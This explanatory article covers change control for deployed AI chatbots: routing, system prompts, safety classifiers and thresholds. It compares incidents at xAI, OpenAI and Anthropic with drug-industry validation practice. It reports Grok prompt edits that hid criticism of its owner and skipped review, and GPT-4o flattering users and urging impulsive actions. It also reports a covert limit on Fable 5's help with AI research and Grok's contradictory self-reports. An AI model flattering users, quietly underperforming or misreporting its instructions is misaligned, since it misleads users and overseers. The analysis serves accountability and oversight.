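# Change control for deployed AI systems, prompts and decision thresholds

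## What can change in a deployed AI system when the model stays the same?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company sets in training and which determine how probable each possible next word is. The software determines which model receives a request, what instructions accompany it, which requests the service refuses, and how words are picked using the model's probabilities. These choices make up the system's *configuration*, which is everything besides the weights that shapes its behaviour. The company that runs the service can change the configuration without training the model again. People who use the service or have built products on it may then get different answers from a model with the same name and weights.

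Other industries have long dealt with changes of this kind. A drug maker follows a written procedure when it adjusts a setting on a tablet press, and so does a bank when it changes a rule in its credit model. AI providers change their systems more often, and the behaviour of those systems is harder to test.

Configuration can greatly affect how a deployed system behaves. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two products built on the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In Fable 5, the version for general use, Anthropic's software sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

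### One request, step by step

In some chatbots, a router chooses which model answers each request, so users who see the same model name may get different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 7 October 2026 "GPT-6" in ChatGPT has meant GPT-6 Sol for most paying customers, GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans, and GPT-6 Astra for anyone who selects the Pro reasoning option. Routing rules can also depend on content or load. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of reasoning models. In March 2026 it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

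The service next places the *system prompt*, the provider's standing instructions, in front of the question. It may add stored memories, retrieved documents and descriptions of tools such as web search. A system prompt is plain text, and in January 2026 OpenAI edited one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. In the well example, an instruction to keep answers short might lead the model to omit a warning about how long to wait before drinking. Tools can change even faster. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 30 October 2026 describes a feature that lets developers replace the tools in a running session, and some replacements take effect the next time the software calls the model.

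If the user attaches a photograph of the well, other software converts it into a form the model can process. A bug in this step made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed the bug on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing the models, and kept both names. It advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations.

A *safety classifier*, which is a smaller model, also scores requests or answers for risk. When a score passes the *decision threshold*, the service blocks the request or sends it to a less capable model (*fallback*). Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to Fable 5. The provider can change either the threshold or the classifier. If a question about chlorine scores 0.4 and the provider lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the service will block a question it answered the day before. Replacing the classifier changes the scores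 themselves. Anthropic originally drew Fable 5's boundary in biology wide enough to catch many requests that were almost certainly benign, as a safety margin. It later let many more of them through by using a classifier that was better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Some services run their checks in stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two stages in Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the input and the output. The checks cover files, memory and search results as well as the user's words, so a harmless question can trigger a fallback because of a document that came with it.

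The model then works on the question for as long as its *reasoning effort* setting allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels for the model, from low to max. The thinking time behind a setting can change while its label stays the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of the GPT-5.2 Thinking settings because users preferred faster answers, and unintentionally reduced it for the Extended setting as well. It reduced the Standard setting again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day, without changing the model's name at any point.

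*Sampling settings* control how the service chooses each word from the model's probabilities. At a low temperature, it nearly always chooses the most probable word, and at a higher one it chooses less probable words more often. Many services let customers set the temperature. The *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value for temperature or for top_p, a related setting that limits the choice to the most probable words. Only OpenAI can therefore adjust these two settings for that model.

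The system may run further checks before it delivers an answer or while it is still working. For some agent tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra carries out a series of actions, OpenAI runs a separate monitor that can stop the conversation for review.

Providers can change prompts, thresholds, temperatures and routing rules quickly, because these are text or numbers that the serving software reads. A new value can apply to the next request once it has reached the servers. A new classifier takes longer because someone has to train and test it first. The GPT-5.2 adjustments, for example, came on consecutive days, 3 and 4 February. Providers often release changes gradually, so two people using the same product can have different configurations for a while.

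### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides providers' post-release changes into model, system and surface layers.

Changes in the model layer alter the weights, for example through further training or through quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and time. People use the phrase "the same model" loosely enough to include quantized versions. Together AI discloses that it hosts OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, whereas Groq does not disclose the precision it uses to host the same weights.

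The system layer includes most of what the well question passed through: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the budget for reasoning. Anthropic made a clear system-layer change on 1 July 2026, when it returned Fable 5 to service with a new safety classifier and unchanged weights. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long bias audits of language models stay valid, cites this case. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked a particular attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could notice those extra flags even though the model had not changed.

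The surface is the place where a user meets the system, such as a chat website or the API, the channel through which other software sends requests. When a conversation that began with Claude Opus 5 continues on another Anthropic model after a safety check, the change is at the surface, although a classifier in the system layer caused it. One surface can also change while another stays stable. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of xAI's Grok 4 with a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, while the API mean was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the shift to an undisclosed configuration change, which is a reasonable inference from the stable API mean, but xAI published nothing to confirm it.

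### Snapshots, aliases and what a name guarantees

Developers who want steady behaviour usually request a model by a precise name. A *snapshot* names one fixed version, while an *alias* is a lasting name that the provider can point at new versions. OpenAI regularly updates the snapshot behind its alias chat-latest, according to its *Chat Latest* page, and the *Changelog* records updates in June, August and October 2026. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

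A model's name is not a reliable guide to whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that the provider can point to a newer model. Older Claude snapshots had a date in their names, and a shorter name without a date was an alias, which Anthropic typically moved within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the undated name has referred to a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026, Facchini notes, although the older name looks like a fixed version.

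Even with a true snapshot, the provider can change other parts of the system that affect the model's behavior. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model name. On the same page, it explains that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Anthropic's "configuration" is evidently narrower than the one defined above. Facchini examined the public terms and documentation of six companies in October 2026 and found no contract that guaranteed a particular model would stay stable.

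Facchini also measured how a model's outputs can change while its name stays the same. He asked language models to act as a venture fund and decide how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, under the same name and over the same number of calls (5,400), the difference was €12,966, and the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Another run five weeks later showed no detectable change in the gap.

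Chat users have less information, since they see only a product name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on a study that questioned Claude Sonnet 5 daily through its chat interface in September 2026. On most days the chatbot gave January 2026 as the end of its training knowledge, but on six days it gave August. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but on those six days its comments were also longer (82.5 against 71.0 on the study's measure) and it scored hypothetical reforms differently. The researchers concluded that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name.

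### Change control, validated state and baseline

*Change control* is a procedure under which every change is proposed, assessed, approved, tested and recorded, and can be reversed. Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate rises above 120 beats a minute, and the nurses, tired of false alarms, want to raise the limit to 130. Turning the dial takes seconds, but under change control somebody first writes down the proposal and the reason for it, and a clinician considers which patients might deteriorate unnoticed between 120 and 130. A named person approves the new limit, a technician checks that the alarm sounds there, and the hospital records both values so that staff can restore the old one. A classifier's decision threshold similarly trades missed dangers against false alarms. AI providers already practise parts of this procedure. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew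 a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

A system is in a *validated state* when documented tests have shown that its present configuration is fit for its intended use. If a hospital tested a heart-rate monitor with its upper limit at 120 beats per minute, changing the limit to 130 ends the validated state, even if 130 later proves better, because the term describes what the evidence covers, not the quality of the setting. Moving the monitor to a ward for newborns, whose healthy hearts often beat faster than 120, also ends the validated state, because the tests no longer match the use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on the theory of software reliability. Changes to the configuration, to what people ask of the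 system and to how assessors judge its answers can each invalidate a different part of the test evidence.

The *baseline* is the recorded configuration that people compare later changes against. For the monitor it might be a limit of 120, an adult ward and a particular software version. For a chatbot service it would have to include the model snapshot, the full text of the system prompt, the versions and thresholds of the classifiers, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the routing rules, the tools and the retrieval sources. Gaps in this record are hard to fill later. Facchini could show that gpt-4.1's behaviour had changed over the year but not why, partly because the 2025 responses were saved without a record of which model had actually answered.

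### Silent changes and uncontrolled changes

Complaints about altered chatbots often confuse two faults. In a *silent change*, the system's behaviour changes but nobody tells the people who rely on it. An *uncontrolled change* skips the review that the organisation's own rules require. In the hospital, a committee that properly approves the limit of 130 but forgets to tell the wards has made a silent change. If a nurse raises the limit without approval, the change is uncontrolled even if the nurse announces it to everyone at the start of the shift.

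Several of these combinations have public examples. Anthropic's July redeployment of Fable 5 appears to have been controlled and not silent. Anthropic announced the new classifier, government researchers tested it, and users received a notice when it blocked a request. The model's launch a few weeks earlier had included a deliberate limit that was silent for the people it affected. Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic had described this in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, but did not notify users when the limit applied to them. Researchers and developers protested, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and the company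 then made the limit visible.

The system-prompt edit that bypassed xAI's review of Grok in May 2025 was both silent and uncontrolled. OpenAI's unintended cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking is harder to classify. Nobody can have approved the cut itself, since it was unintended, but OpenAI may have reviewed the wider change and missed it. The entry explaining the cut is dated 4 February, 25 days after it happened.

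Abraham and Bucknall count a change as silent unless the provider ties it to a named version and an effective date, so a general remark about "improvements" is not enough. Silent changes and unreviewed changes need different remedies, because a public notice does not make an unreviewed threshold safe, and a careful internal review does not tell a hospital or bank that its tests of the old configuration may no longer apply. A change can also turn out badly even if it is tested and announced. In April 2025, OpenAI did both for an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because the model had begun to flatter its users.

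## What has gone wrong when prompts and settings were changed?

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each explained in public how a change to a running chatbot went wrong. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves, which decided what to reveal, although users and journalists could check parts of it. In two of the cases somebody skipped the company's review. In most of the others the company examined the change beforehand and released the fault anyway.

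### Grok's system prompt, February to July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use Grok on its own website or tag it in a thread on the social network X, where anyone can read the reply. xAI did not hide Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 several users noticed a new line in it, an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

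A single xAI employee was able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and xAI learned of the problem from outsiders. This weakens Babuschkin's claim that the system was working as it should since xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, though he was right that the open prompt let outsiders find it.

In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, they made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies on X, according to the company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok's replies on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO Max, contained passages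 about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence.

Users posted screenshots the same day, and CNBC reproduced the replies from several accounts, as CNBC Africa reported. Grok's answers about its own instructions didn't help explain what had happened. At first they stated that it had instructions to address the topic, but by Thursday morning they denied it. The strange replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

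xAI then made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed. As VentureBeat pointed out, the company did not say who had made the edit, what exactly it contained or how it had got past the approval process. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the new checks fit the gap. A missing permission setting, for example, needs a different repair from a senior employee's misuse of emergency access.

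Less than eight weeks later Grok failed more seriously. On 8 July its account on X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the failure to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that runs earlier in the chain than the reply account, and this code unexpectedly added retired instructions to the ones Grok was using, so by xAI's explanation nobody had deliberately edited the prompt.

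To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see how the answers change. They blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. These two look like ordinary style advice, and a reviewer who read them on their own would probably have approved them, but in a thread full of hateful posts, reflecting the tone means writing a hateful reply.

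xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose a few days earlier. Over the weekend of 4 July it updated the public prompt and told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. The timing gives xAI's explanation some support, since the crisis came within a day of the 7 July update, but the weekend edit may have contributed.

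xAI has kept its promise to publish prompts only in part. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the line about offending the politically correct in the history of Grok's published prompts and found that it had never appeared there. xAI updated the published copy by hand, he noted, so the public could be reading one prompt while Grok ran on another. He suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. The practice of publishing did survive. In November 2025, xAI was still regularly releasing the full text for several Grok products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and logged the changes, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

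There is less evidence on the other two promises. The passages Engadget quotes do not show whether anyone reviewed the July update. A rule against unreviewed edits to the prompt file might not cover a code change that alters the prompt indirectly. The update ran for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it saw the bad replies that morning, so it took at least about three hours after that to switch the account off. If a monitoring team was on duty overnight, it did not stop the update from running for 16 hours.

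### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of its GPT-4o model, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had come to rely on it for personal advice.

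OpenAI had changed the model's weights through further training, so this was not strictly a configuration change. To users, however, it looked much like the Grok incidents, because a familiar product behaved differently under the same name. OpenAI's first fix was to edit the system prompt. The company also described its release checks in unusual detail, and a prompt edit that went through the same checks could fail in the same way.

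OpenAI's checks included automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

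A larger A/B test might not have helped. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the extra agreement then looks like an improvement in the test.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the fault. The changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each looked beneficial individually. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined model before release but missed the effect because it had no test for sycophancy.

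By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The restoration took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The prompt edit was faster, but it also changed a service with hundreds of millions of users during an incident, and OpenAI's account includes no test results for it.

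OpenAI expected the update to have a subtle effect and did not actively announce it. It later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. It has kept this promise inconsistently. Its release notes cover some small prompt edits, but it was weeks late in explaining its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time.

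OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The last was the largest change, because it applies even when the only evidence against a model is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. Under that rule, the testers' remarks in April could have stopped the update.

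### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a Claude model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Users complained for about six weeks in the spring of 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. Developers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

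The first change lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. In February, Anthropic had set the default for Claude Opus 4.6 to high, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the reason, and users could switch back to high. Most did not, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Complaints continued, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default and called its earlier decision the wrong trade-off.

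The tests correctly showed the direction of the change, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. The episode also shows how strongly a default influences which setting people use. Anthropic had disclosed the change and let users opt out, yet most stayed on the default, which the company later judged to be wrong for them.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. While Claude works on a task, the software keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic's servers also store a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next step cheaper and faster. The servers discard this copy after a period of inactivity, so resuming the session then means processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports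 a discussion in which Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that, for a very long session, this could use up a large part of a customer's allowance.

Anthropic wanted to make resuming a conversation cheaper by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A coding mistake made the software remove it at every later step too. The model kept editing files with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also left the stored copies out of step with the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

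This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most of the sessions that staff looked at. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. They later tested an automated reviewer on the faulty code, using two Claude models. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

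The third change was to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

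Anthropic does not name the test or explain what a 3% drop means for a programmer. When a company runs many tests, one score may fall by a few per cent by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show a similar drop. According to Anthropic, the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The company wrote it with Opus 4.7's wordiness in mind, but it also affected the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

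The three changes overlapped confusingly. The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. The changes affected different models and kinds of session, so two users could have quite different complaints on the same day. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

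Users had better evidence than Anthropic's tests provided in at least one respect, because they had records of long, real sessions. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in her report.

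In response, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. For any change that might make the model less capable in exchange for some other benefit, it will use a staged rollout and a soak period, during which engineers watch the change before going further. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

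These measures fit the faults well. Testing each model separately would help when an instruction spills over to older models, and staff who use the public version are more likely to meet the bugs that customers meet. However, the list doesn't include a promise to tell users about every prompt edit. Anthropic offered to explain product decisions through a new X account and GitHub discussion threads, which leaves it to decide which edits to explain. One critic quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one, which meant that the scores described a baseline no longer in use.

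InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user described a general instruction to be "short and concise", not the limits of 25 and 100 words, so Anthropic could have removed those limits, as it said, and left a milder instruction in place. Other users complained that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect and shows this only in its detailed logs. Anthropic's account does not address this routing choice.

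### Reports since May 2026

Later incidents are less well documented. The clearest is the September image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI fixed and disclosed within days. On 27 October, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services on OpenAI's status page. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" can mean slow answers as well as poor ones.

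Users of Google's Gemini app reported a sudden increase in refusals in late August 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected complaints that the app was blocking harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The site, which campaigns against AI's harms, blames an app update of about 26 August whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Reviews posted after the update gave the app an average of 3.86 stars, down from 4.66. Many people were evidently unhappy, but we cannot tell from ratings whether Google had moved a threshold, replaced a classifier, edited a prompt or changed the model. The site also cites a technical report on the filters' errors, but its author posted it on 9 August, before the update, so it is not evidence of what the update did.

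Two other reports from the same month are less substantial. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed a period of bizarre answers to a technical glitch, while xAI said that its services were operational. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, Graham Barlow reported that ChatGPT had used the f-word, unprompted, to describe a character's actions during a casual chat about the series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he found two discussions of it on Reddit. In both cases, users noticed a change in behaviour before any public explanation, as they had with Grok and Claude Code.

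### How much does skipped review explain?

The table compares the seven changes that a company has explained in detail or whose cause it has at least confirmed. The last column shows the time from the start of the release until the company had reversed the change or switched the system off.

| Change | What changed | Review beforehand | Disclosure | Test results before release | Who noticed | Days to reversal |
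|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A line in the system prompt about Musk and Trump | None | No announcement, but users could read the prompt | None reported | Users reading the prompt | Start date unknown; reversed at once after complaints |
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction in the system prompt on a political topic | Someone got round it | Explained more than a day later | None reported | Users on X | About 1 or less |
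| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions, brought back by a code update | Unknown | Explained several days later | None reported | xAI's staff, by the company's account, with the replies already public | Less than 1 (16 hours) |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's weights | Yes | Thin release notes | Good scores and A/B results; some testers uneasy | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 5 |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | The default, from high to medium | Yes | Message in the program | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users | 34 |
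| Claude Code, caching | The handling of old reasoning | Yes, several code reviews | No advance notice reported | Passed | Users | 15 |
| Claude Code, length limit | An instruction in the system prompt | Weeks of internal testing | No separate notice reported | No decline found | Users complained; broader tests found the cause | 4 |

Only the February and May edits to Grok clearly escaped review. A system that blocks a prompt's release until a second person approves it would have stopped both, provided nobody could switch it off alone. Stricter approval would have done little to prevent the problems with the four changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, because people with the authority to approve them had seen the available evidence and were satisfied. They lacked a test for sycophancy, a test that left a session idle for an hour, a broader set of coding tasks, and a better idea of what users would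 give up for speed.

If xAI's explanation of Grok's July failure is correct, the model received different instructions from the ones the company intended to use. Another control, an automatic comparison of the full text sent to the model with an approved baseline, would have revealed the extra lines before any user saw a reply, without anyone having to judge whether the lines were dangerous.

How quickly each company acted seems to have depended largely on how easy the fault was to see. Grok's replies were public and grotesque, so one screenshot was enough to prove that something had gone wrong. Claude Code sometimes gives poor answers even when nothing has changed, so it took thousands of session files to show a pattern. Complaints are slower still when nobody reads the output. One programmer quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work a drop in quality stays hidden until "3 tasks downstream".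 The published cases probably under-represent small declines, because a company that receives few complaints has little reason to investigate.

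## How do drug and device makers keep validated software validated?

An error in a drug factory's software can produce weak tablets that look exactly like good ones, so nobody may complain for months. A similar problem slowed Anthropic's search for the faults in Claude Code. Because weak tablets can go unnoticed, regulators require drug makers to show that software affecting a medicine's quality works before they rely on it, and to control every change afterwards.

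### Validating a laboratory system

Validation starts from the *intended use*, a written account of how the company will rely on the system. Many factories keep their chemists' measurements in a database called a laboratory information management system. Suppose a tablet must contain between 95.0% and 105.0% of the amount of drug on its label, and the system marks each batch as passing or failing. The company lists what it needs the system to do, such as failing every result outside the approved limits and stopping analysts from changing those limits. It then considers how a fault in each function could harm a patient. If a limit is wrong, the company could release a weak medicine, so it tests the limit check more thoroughly than the layout of a printed report.

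Companies usually test the system in three stages borrowed from the testing of factory equipment. The 2015 text of Annex 15 of the European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines describes them. In *installation qualification*, technicians check that the right version of the software is on the right server and that its settings match the written specification. In *operational qualification*, testers try each function, especially near its limits. They might enter results of 94.9%, 95.0%, 105.0% and 105.1% and confirm that the system passes only 95.0% and 105.0%. They would also try to change a limit from an ordinary analyst's account and confirm that the system blocks the change. In *performance qualification*, the laboratory's own staff use the system for their normal work, with real samples and a realistic workload.

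A table links every requirement to the test that covers it, so a requirement without a test is easy to see. The quality unit, a department with authority to reject the factory's products, reviews the test results and releases the system for use. The configuration in the approved documents becomes the baseline, and a later change to a limit in that configuration ends the validated state until new tests support the change.

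### How a change goes through

Suppose the laboratory finds that the tablets lose almost 1% of their drug in storage, and its manager wants to fail any new batch below 96.0%. The manager files a change request with the current limit, the proposed one and the reason. People from the laboratory, production, IT and regulatory affairs then assess what the change could affect. They look for other calculations that use the limit, instructions that quote it and batches still being tested. They also check the medicine's marketing approval, because it may include the limit. Under US rules, a company can generally tighten an approved limit and report the change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its next annual report, but it needs the FDA's approval before it loosens one.

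The company next classifies the change, which determines how much testing it needs and who must sign. Companies define their own classes, and many let routine changes, such as adding a user, follow a procedure that the quality unit has already approved. Many also let staff make emergency changes first and complete the assessment soon afterwards. Classifying a change too low can weaken every later step, because lower classes receive less scrutiny.

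The quality unit then approves or rejects the proposal. US drug regulations require this unit to approve any change to a specification or test procedure. Its independence matters because laboratory and production staff are often under pressure to ship. The unit also approves the test plan in advance, so nobody can choose the pass mark after seeing the results. An independent unit at OpenAI might still have approved the flattering version of GPT-4o, but someone not responsible for shipping it would have had to explain in writing why the testers' doubts did not matter.

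Testers try the new limit in a copy of the system, using results of 95.9% and 96.0%. They also rerun some older tests to check that the limits for other products have not changed, and they practise restoring the old value. Once the tests pass, an authorised person enters the limit in the live system and a second person compares it with the approved form. The release instructions specify the first batch to which the new limit applies.

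The finished record contains both values, the reason, the assessment, the test results and the signatures. Under Annex 15, the company should also check afterwards, where appropriate, that the change had the expected effect. Staff review the whole system every year or two, or more often if it is critical. They look at incidents, upgrades, access rights and all the changes since the last review, because changes that were acceptable individually may together have taken the system outside what the original tests covered.

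This procedure might not have caught the Claude Code caching bug, but its record would have made the cause easier to find, because investigators could have listed everything that changed shortly before the complaints began.

### Catching edits that skip the procedure

A written procedure cannot stop somebody from changing a setting without telling anyone. The US regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, has also required technical safeguards since 1997. A company must restrict system access to authorised people and check that each person has the authority for each action they attempt. The system must also keep an *audit trail*, an automatic, time-stamped log of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a new value must not hide the old one.

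In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce several parts of the regulation, including its specific requirements for audit trails and validation, although it continued to enforce the underlying manufacturing rules. Its 2018 guidance on data integrity put more emphasis on these controls again. The FDA recommended that companies use technical means to restrict who can change specifications and settings, and that they give administrator rights to people who are not responsible for the content of the records, which would help prevent an analyst from changing a limit after a batch fails.

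The European counterpart, Annex 11, took effect in its present form in 2011. It explicitly covers changes to "system configurations" and permits them only under a defined procedure. Companies must decide from a risk assessment whether a system needs an audit trail, document the reason for any change to important data, and review the trail regularly. They must also evaluate each system periodically to confirm that it remains in a valid state.

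An audit trail usually records only what people do through the application itself, so it can miss a setting changed by a database administrator or a supplier's update. Careful companies therefore export the live settings from time to time and compare them line by line with the approved baseline, which reveals differences even when there is no record of a change. According to xAI, a code update indirectly altered Grok's prompt in July 2025, so a log of edits to the prompt file might have shown nothing unusual.

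European regulators are revising Annex 11. They published a draft on 7 July 2025, along with a revised Chapter 4 on documentation and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, according to *Annex 11 Draft*. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* explains that the revision would require companies to manage risk at every stage of a system's life, keep its requirements up to date and supervise outside suppliers more closely. It would also strengthen the rules on audit trails and security. Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025) expected a final version around the middle of 2026, but Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three texts as "works in progress" on 25 November 2026. The 2011 version of Annex 11 therefore still applies.

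### A technician moves a limit

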